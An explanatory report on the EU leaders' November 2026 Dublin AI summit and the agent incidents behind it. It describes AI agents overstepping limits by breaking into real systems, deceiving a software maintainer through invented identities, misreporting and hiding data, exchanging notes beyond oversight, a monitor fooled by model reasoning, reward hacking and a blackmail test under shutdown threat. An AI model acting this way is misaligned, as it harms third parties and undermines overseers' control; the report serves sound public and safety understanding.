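# Rogue AI agents as a safety concern at the EU leaders' summit in Dublin, November 2026

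## What was the Dublin summit, and what is a rogue AI agent?

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the 27 European Union countries met in Dublin to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). It was their first summit mainly on AI, and it followed months of alarm about AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents had done things nobody asked them to do, including entering real computer systems without permission. The press calls such agents "rogue". A Reuters report from the day of the summit, carried by Dunya News as *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* (2026), gave "a series of incidents involving rogue AI agents" as a cause of the alarm, but did not name any incident or define the term.

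António Costa, the President of the European Council, chaired the meeting at the Convention Centre Dublin, and the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, hosted it, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). The agenda covered Europe's competitiveness in AI and the technology's risks, and Ukraine became a second major topic shortly before the meeting. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reported that two outsiders joined the leaders for the AI discussion: Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers.

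### The European Council and its informal meetings

The European Council consists of the EU's 27 heads of state or government, its own president, and the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2026 António Costa was president of the European Council and Ursula von der Leyen was President of the Commission. The national leaders elect the European Council's president for a term of two and a half years, renewable once, according to the European Union's *European Council* page. The body usually decides by consensus, but if it votes, only the heads of state or government can take part, so Costa and von der Leyen have no vote.

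The European Council began in 1974 as an informal forum, and its own timeline puts its first meeting also in Dublin, on 11 March 1975. Treaties later gave it a formal role and then, in 2009, the status of an EU institution. It still cannot pass laws. A new law on AI agents would normally start as a Commission proposal and then need the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 governments sit. The leaders have their influence earlier, when they set the EU's agenda. They traditionally do this by adopting "conclusions", which the University of Groningen's *European Council* guide describes as texts that identify issues of concern and actions to take.

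The European Council and the Council of the European Union are easy to confuse, and journalists sometimes call either one "the Council". The rotating presidency belongs to the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers. EU countries hold it for six months each, and Ireland's turn fell in the second half of 2026. The country in the chair runs most of the ministers' meetings and looks for compromises between governments. Cyprus held the presidency just before Ireland. Papunen and Zamponi (2026), in *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23–24 April 2026*, describe how the Cypriot presidency had to put figures into the negotiating draft of the EU's 2028–2034 budget, and how the country's president signed an economic roadmap on behalf of the ministers' Council.

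By custom, the country holding the presidency also hosts an informal meeting of the leaders, which is why the AI discussion took place in Dublin. Ireland hosted the meeting, and Costa sent the invitations and chaired it.

At an informal meeting, unlike a regular summit, EU leaders adopt no formal conclusions, so there is no agreed text for the Commission or anybody else to carry out. The Irish presidency's notice for the 13 November meeting, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, says that the format supports "open political discussion and strategic reflection".

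Such talks can still lead to later agreements. On 12 February 2026 the leaders spent a day at Alden Biesen, a Belgian castle, discussing the weakness of the European economy. They issued no conclusions there either, which Papunen and Worum (2026) treat as usual in *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat*. But they broadly agreed on seven lines of work, from simpler rules to cheaper energy, and von der Leyen promised to bring a roadmap to the regular meeting in March. The Commission, the Parliament and the Cypriot presidency signed it a month late, on 24 April. It was a timetable for later decisions, with targets for agreement by the end of 2027. An informal meeting in the autumn of 2025, under the Danish presidency, also came before a formal one. The leaders discussed defence projects such as a "drone wall", and Costa said that the formal meeting, later in October,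 would be "decision time" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

Nothing the leaders said in Dublin could therefore bind an AI company or change a rule by itself. Because there was no agreed text, the public record rests mostly on what Costa, von der Leyen and individual leaders told the press, and it is sometimes hard to tell a shared position from one speaker's emphasis. Any firmer commitment would have to come later. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) gives 26 and 27 November as the dates of the next European Council meeting, and reports Costa saying that the EU would return to AI in February 2027.

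### Three gatherings in Dublin

Dublin hosted three large political gatherings within about a month, two of them in the same building on consecutive days, so their guests and subjects are easy to mix up.

Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment held the International AI Summit on 14 October at the RDS, a Dublin events venue. It opened a "European AI Innovation Month" of events across the EU and had no role in EU decision-making. The theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", and the Irish presidency's *International AI Summit* page said heads of government, chief executives, investors and academics would attend. *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) reported that industry speakers dominated and that the programme included no civil society organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president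 responsible for technology, said that hacking incidents and "so-called rogue AI" undermine trust in the technology, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent incidents "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

On 12 November the European Political Community (EPC) held its ninth summit, at the Convention Centre. European leaders created the EPC in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it includes many countries outside the EU, such as Britain and Ukraine. About 50 leaders attended the summit, and Martin called it the biggest gathering of international leaders that Ireland had ever hosted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*. The summit focused mainly on security. The EPC is even looser than an informal European Council.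 The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) noted that participants at the first meeting described the EPC as a platform for dialogue among equals, which is why they issued no declaration, and that they did not intend it to replace EU policies.

The next day the 27 EU leaders met in the same building, without their neighbours, for the meeting about AI. The figure of 50 leaders that appears in coverage of both days does not apply to this meeting.

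The meeting of 13 November, which headlines called the EU's "first AI summit", was the first that EU leaders devoted to AI, which had previously been one item among many. The claim rests on Costa's invitation letter, which asked for "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level" on the opportunities of AI and its effects on economies and societies. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI — later this year* (2026) had reported in July that such a meeting was planned. Governments had held international summits on AI since 2023, when Britain hosted one at Bletchley Park, and France had hosted another in Paris in February 2025. The EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024. After the Alden Biesen retreat, Costa had also listed AI, together with defence, space and several other sectors, among those that leaders thought Europe should protect and reinforce.

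### How an AI agent works

An agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary computer program that surrounds the model. The model cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. The program gives the model a list of available tools, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the program carries it out.

The two parts work in a loop:

1. A person gives the agent a goal.
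2. The model writes a plan, or at least a first step.
3. The model requests an action with one of its tools, and the program performs it.
4. The program adds the result to the text that the model has in front of it.
5. The model reads the longer text and requests the next action, which may follow the plan or depart from it.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

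Suppose a librarian asks an agent to find a free Thursday evening in March for a public talk and to book the reading room. The agent can use the library's calendar and an email account. It reads the calendar, which shows two free Thursdays, and emails both dates to the speaker. The speaker can only manage the later one, so the agent enters that date in the calendar, reads the calendar again to check the booking, and reports back. The librarian's one-sentence request led to four actions that nobody approved individually. Nobody could have listed them all beforehand, because the date depended on the speaker's reply.

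This makes agents useful, but it also creates risk. An agent is limited by its instructions and by its access, meaning the accounts, passwords and network connections it can use. Its access often allows more than its instructions call for. The library's calendar account can probably delete other people's bookings, although the librarian never mentioned deleting anything. Nobody notices this gap as long as every step the agent takes stays within what the librarian had in mind.

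### What "rogue" can mean

Now suppose a colleague's reading group has already booked the room for every Thursday in March, and the agent deletes that booking to make space. The librarian gets her booking through a step she did not ask for and would have refused. The calendar worked correctly and nobody intended harm, but the agent exceeded its permissions on its own. Safety researchers would treat this as a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. Here only the means were unintended. Although the word "rogue" suggests rebellion, an agent can exceed its permissions without a grudge or a secret long-term plan, and the deletion alone would be poor evidence of either.

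The press also calls an agent "rogue" when a person misuses it. A member of staff could tell the library's agent to search the director's private emails, or an outsider could send the library a message with instructions meant for the agent instead of the staff. In both cases, a person wants the harmful result and uses the agent to get it. Deliberate attacks were on many people's minds in Dublin that week. Carolan describes hacks of supermarket refrigeration systems that affected 13 Irish shops, and bomb threats against Irish media that the government thought likely to be part of "a co-ordinated campaign of disruption". Coverage of the summit mentioned such attacks alongside worries about AI, but more attacks by people would not be evidence that agents are exceeding their permissions.

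Sometimes the software is broken. If the calendar shows times in the wrong time zone, the agent will book the room for the wrong hour. The result may be a nuisance, or something much worse in a hospital or power station, but it is an ordinary fault of a kind computer systems had long before agents existed.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The police can look for a person who misuses an agent, and an engineer can repair a faulty calendar. When an agent exceeds its permissions, there may be no culprit to find and no broken part to replace. The developer then has to change how the model behaves, or the operator has to narrow the agent's access so that a harmful action does little damage, and preferably both. This report is mainly about agents that exceed their permissions, and it covers misuse and faults where a case also involves them.

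Some real cases are hard to classify. An instruction may be so vague that two reasonable people would disagree about what it allowed. Or a researcher may tell an agent to attack a practice target inside a test environment, a closed computer system that the agent is not meant to leave, and the agent may go on to enter a real company's system. This looks a little like misuse, because a person asked for an attack. There may also have been a fault, if somebody left a way out when setting up the test environment. But the researcher gave permission to attack only the practice target, so under the division used here the case belongs with the agents that exceeded their permissions, even if a person's mistake made that possible.

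## Which incidents were behind the alarm?

The Reuters story carried by Dunya News dated the alarm over rogue agents to "recent months", while Stanciuc, who writes for the technology site The Next Web, referred to "a year of incidents". Neither article lists the incidents, but there are few candidates. Between late July and late October 2026, two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a British government institute published several reports about agents that had acted on real computer systems without permission.

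Journalists soon joined these reports into one story. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) covered the first disclosure for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Two weeks later, Scientific American covered the British case in *AI agents went rogue again*. The Next Web, Stanciuc's outlet, had covered that case in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* and Anthropic's cases in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the companies' announcements had "rattled policymakers".

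"Recent months" and "a year" can be partly reconciled, because the companies and the institute published all their reports in the four months before the summit, but the earliest break-in happened in January.

One case that became public in the spring fits the label "rogue" less well, because researchers had told the model to try to escape. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got out of a test environment, reached the internet, messaged a researcher and published details of what it had done. The later cases caused more alarm because nobody had asked the agents to do what they did.

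The main incidents happened in one order and became public in another:

| When it happened | Developer and model | Whose systems or services | When staff found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties, unnamed | August at the earliest | 9 September |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Three organisations, unnamed | 24 July | 30 July |
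| May to July 2026 | OpenAI: a research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, Hugging Face and accounts on other services | 19 July, after missed signs in May | 21 July |
| 18 July 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Philadelphia police website | More than two months later | 9 October |
| 25 to 28 July 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5; OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol (tested by the British institute) | GitHub and its users | 28 July | 4 August |

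### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The first and biggest disclosure came from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gave a much longer account.

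Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, the agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and the test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. Some of the exercises may have no solution. There were 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of those the agents later discussed with one another.

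The incidents began in May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software service that many of them could reach, although they were supposed to work separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but its significance did not reach the people who led the response to the next problem. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The rebuild incidentally deleted the notes. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging notes again.

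Agents stuck on their exercises began to look for answers in other people's systems. On 9 July one of them took control of part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, but found nothing useful. On 10 July another collected and shared 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that were exposed on the internet. From 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. They ran programs on dozens of machines, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, a large group of linked computers, at OpenAI itself.

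The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the correct flag, many of them for days, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading to require more than the flag, which OpenAI's version did not. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion in its own systems, and the company announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised them. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, 68 days after the first unauthorised note and eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Investigators linked the alert to the breach on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day. OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

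OpenAI said the intrusion did not affect its customer data or products. In its July updates, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI notified the services' owners but did not name them in those updates.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded warmly. He thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued for his company's open approach, saying "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called what happened a "significant security incident", as Fatimah reported.

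OpenAI restricted access to the research model, paused part of its training on models meant for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI says it expects staff to pause the activity themselves unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It describes fully automatic shutdown as still a goal, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that the new system pauses activity automatically if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models'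 behaviour.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had done anything similar. On 23 July the company stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing transcripts, the logs of what a model writes and does in a test. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it published on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed involved a break-in, roughly one in 23,500. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company that month to disclose hacks of real organisations by its own models.

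In Anthropic's tests, unlike OpenAI's, the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. The task was again to find a hidden flag by breaking into a machine, this time one belonging to a made-up company. The models ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

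In one test, the made-up company happened to share its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but the model never stopped for that reason. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. Anthropic did not mention any deletion in its July report, but added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

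In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was installed and run by 15 real systems during the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure, including a database. The model had not picked this company as a target, and had no information that the company existed when it published the package.

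An unreleased research model caused the third incident. When it could not reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application. Late in the run, it concluded that this target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped. Anthropic presented this as encouraging in July but was less sure by September, because the model continued the attack most of the time when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript.

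The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed. It told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything either. Anthropic did not name any of the three.

Anthropic found a fourth case in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed, while it was gathering material for METR. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic's assessment of 9 September gives few other details, although the company considers the case no more severe than the other three. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found no further incident of similar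 severity. By then the company had notified everybody affected.

Anthropic also took back part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. News stories from July and September can therefore give different causes for the same event.

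Irregular, whose tests were involved in all four cases, defended the practice of testing. In a statement in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, the company said more capable models needed "more carefully controlled" testing environments and promised a white paper.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes the company's own remedies. Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. Before restarting them, it installed a monitor that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who work with unreleased models under reduced safeguards now have to keep the test environment off the internet by default, check the connection before every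 evaluation, make sure that the task has a solution, and state what is off limits. They should use the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than the claim "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. SecurityWeek reported that METR's outside investigation of the four incidents was to run for eight weeks at first, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

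### The British test

The next disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a hacking test. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

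AISI had run an exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

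In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project on the developer platform GitHub. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a human maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run harmful code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

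The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received some of it was suspicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test and that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". It told GitHub before publication, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had approached, and contacted other affected parties.

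AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary before. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. AISI only partly blamed this mistake, since agents in some other runs went outside the exercise even with complete instructions. The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", and it could not say when, or whether, the agents had realised that they were dealing with real people.

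AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation and is adding live monitoring and finer network controls. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### OpenAI's six further cases

On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected behaviour, all from training or evaluation. They were milder than the Hugging Face break-in, and most of the examples in the press concern what a model wrote or concealed. *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes a research model that added instructions to its own notes to disregard its normal limits. In another case a model told itself to invent missing data, and an agent left itself a reminder to hide information that did not match.

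One of the cases in Chan's article clearly reached beyond OpenAI. An agent had worked out the answer to a question by running code, but it needed an online source to cite, so it put a file on the public internet without asking the user first. The article mentions no break-in or damage in this case, and it dates the individual cases only to "the past months".

At the same time, OpenAI introduced a standing procedure that included a new way for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company would also track, investigate and disclose such cases more systematically, including those in which models act without authorisation, evade oversight or coordinate with one another. OpenAI warned that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models "at maximum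 speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

### Claude on real websites

Up to this point the break-ins had all happened while agents were doing hacking exercises. Anthropic's next report, a month before the Dublin summit, was about more ordinary work. It appeared on 9 October as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and covered four kinds of action:

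- Claude ran commands on a server by taking advantage of a basic software flaw.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should have stopped.
- It got hold of data that was supposed to require an access token or a fee.
- It worked around the limits on a tool that it used to fetch web pages.

The detailed examples involved tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it gets around the obstacle instead of stopping.

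Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organisations in its examples, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it left out some details for the same reason. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

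One affected party, the Philadelphia police, did speak publicly. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open murder cases. The model submitted the tip form as though it might have information about one of the killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police later found the message in the site's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached an investigator. The same article mentions a second case, in which a model submitted forms to another government website that Anthropic did not identify.

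The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Most of the delay seems to have occurred because Anthropic hadn't noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company discovered it more than two months after it was sent, which would leave less than three weeks before the company told the police. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had finished before then.

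This did little to calm the police department, which was angry that it had gone months without notice (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). In a statement quoted by Fortune, the department reminded the company that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". It wanted technology companies to take every step necessary to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The incident did almost no practical damage, but it was probably the easiest of them all for a newspaper reader to picture.

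Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures were in place, according to PyTorchKR. It also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The company thought that task descriptions specifying the permitted targets and actions might have prevented some of the failures. But it accepted that better test instructions could be only part of the remedy, because people give agents vague tasks every day.

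### Were any European systems affected?

Neither the companies nor AISI identified a victim in the European Union. Most of the organisations they named are American. Hugging Face comes closest to being an EU victim, with French founders and a Paris office, but its headquarters are in New York. AISI is in Britain, which is outside the EU, and the agents did not attack the institute's own systems.

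The published accounts still do not rule out European victims. OpenAI wrote that its agents had taken credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions, but did not name them. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations that Claude broke into and gave no locations for the 15 systems that installed the harmful package. AISI did not identify the software maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive or the other people it contacted. PyPI and GitHub both have users worldwide, so an agent acting through either can reach a European company or programmer even if nobody aimed it at Europe.

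## What do the incidents show about the danger?

Observers disagreed about what the incidents meant. Some took them as early signs of AI models that nobody will be able to control. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic cited the break-ins in a warning covered by Fortune (2026), and said the field still had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Others blamed engineering failures, such as leaving a test environment open to the internet or giving an agent too much access, and thought more careful work would prevent a repeat. Still others thought the harm was small and the word "rogue" exaggerated it.

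An incident can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, an agent may reach a real company because a test was badly built, attack it because of how the agent's developer trained it, and do little damage because someone there was alert.

### How a restriction becomes an obstacle

The library's booking agent deleted a booking, but not out of malice. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, probably explains much of this kind of behaviour. The model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

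Suppose a developer trains the agent this way, and the grading program checks only whether the speaker has the room on a Thursday. The agent gets full marks whether it finds a free evening or deletes the reading group's booking. It gets nothing if it reports that every Thursday is taken, even though the librarian would want that report. After thousands of such exercises, the agent will tend to treat other bookings as obstacles and delete them, without any ill will.

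The developer can deduct points for deleting bookings, but only after thinking of that shortcut, and there will be others. More capable models find more of these shortcuts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes models becoming better at "gaming" their rewards as they improve, which can include bypassing safety measures if that raises the score.

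Agents are most tempted to use forbidden methods when a task has no permitted solution, because every honest attempt fails. In several of the 2026 incidents, including OpenAI's and the British one, the task had no permitted solution at the outset or appeared to the agents to have none. In the PyPI case, one step towards publishing Claude Mythos 5's package required a payment, so the model tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. Nothing suggests that it sought money for anything except the task.

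This account is plausible, but nobody has shown that it fully explains the incidents. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause for Mythos 5's habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence. The habit appeared during reinforcement learning. If the rewards were teaching it directly, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it didn't. Adding more exercises meant to teach good behaviour reduced it.

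Models that learn to cheat in training may also develop worse behaviour. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study of "reward hacking", the researchers' term for earning a score by cheating. An experimental model trained on real coding exercises from Claude's development began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

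### Were the tests to blame?

The engineering explanation best fits Anthropic's four break-ins. The company believes none would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its instructions also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. In a letter to the US Congress, Anthropic wrote that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with a critic that the company could have handled the matter better, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

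The Next Web gave much the same explanation in September, writing that the test environment had accidentally misled the model, "and the model believed it".

Anthropic's closer study makes that last part doubtful. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript and changed the evidence in front of it to see whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer that the model was on the real internet, it mentioned possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the task that had led up to it. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The signs were therefore recognisable, but having a task to finish seems to have made the model less likely to recognise them.

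Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and the test network could reach it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A better-written assignment might well have prevented that break-in, but it is less clear that one would have stopped Mythos 5.

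The engineering explanation accounts for less in other incidents. The British institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Claude was working on an ordinary web task when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and no barrier had failed. Good barriers still help. In August, Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited set-up mistakes, but it found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own containment software to reach something outside.

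### Are the models out of control?

The incidents fall well short of loss of control, if that means models with plans of their own that people cannot stop. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four break-ins. In the other incidents, OpenAI's agents did exchange notes and an agent in the British test did edit its posts to look harmless, but those agents also seem to have been trying to finish their exercises.

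People also managed to stop the agents once they noticed them. The weakness was in detection, which came late at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Better monitoring should shorten such delays, but some monitors can be misled. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. However, monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the same reasoning that led the model to disregard the warning signs persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated and no real harm was taking place.

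METR, the research group that later investigated several of the incidents, had studied the question of control more directly before OpenAI's first disclosure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal version.

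David Rein, who searched for weaknesses from inside Anthropic, found overly broad permissions and work that was not monitored. He also found that the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process, so in the spring of 2026 they could not yet do meaningful damage.

### Small harm and a loaded word

The incidents caused little known harm compared with the alarm they raised. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal only for Claude's actions on real websites, which it disclosed in October, and it called the four break-ins serious. The company was judging its own product, although the police department's account of the false tip, which no investigator saw, supports its judgement in that case.

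The limited harm in these incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because other people did much to limit it. In the British test, for example, a software maintainer refused the agent's code. If the maintainer had been busier or more trusting, the same behavior by the agent could have put harmful code into software that other people use.

Moody (2026) raises a separate objection, to the word "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, he calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it gives human qualities to a thing, and says it makes for good headlines but hides the important issues. He has a point. The title of a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", could refer to agents acting on their own or to criminals using them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed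 "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

However, Moody's article also covers researchers' calls to slow AI development, and Moody was not arguing for calm. People can reject the word and still worry about the danger.

### How often do agents misbehave?

Researchers have measured rates from nearly every attempt down to fewer than one in 10,000, depending mostly on the situation they put the model in.

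The best-known high figure comes from tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. It placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and let the model discover, for example, that people there planned to shut it down. The Jerusalem Post reported that the model attempted blackmail or other misconduct in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios, and that other developers' models showed similar patterns. In one run, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, so the figure applies to those conditions rather than to ordinary use.

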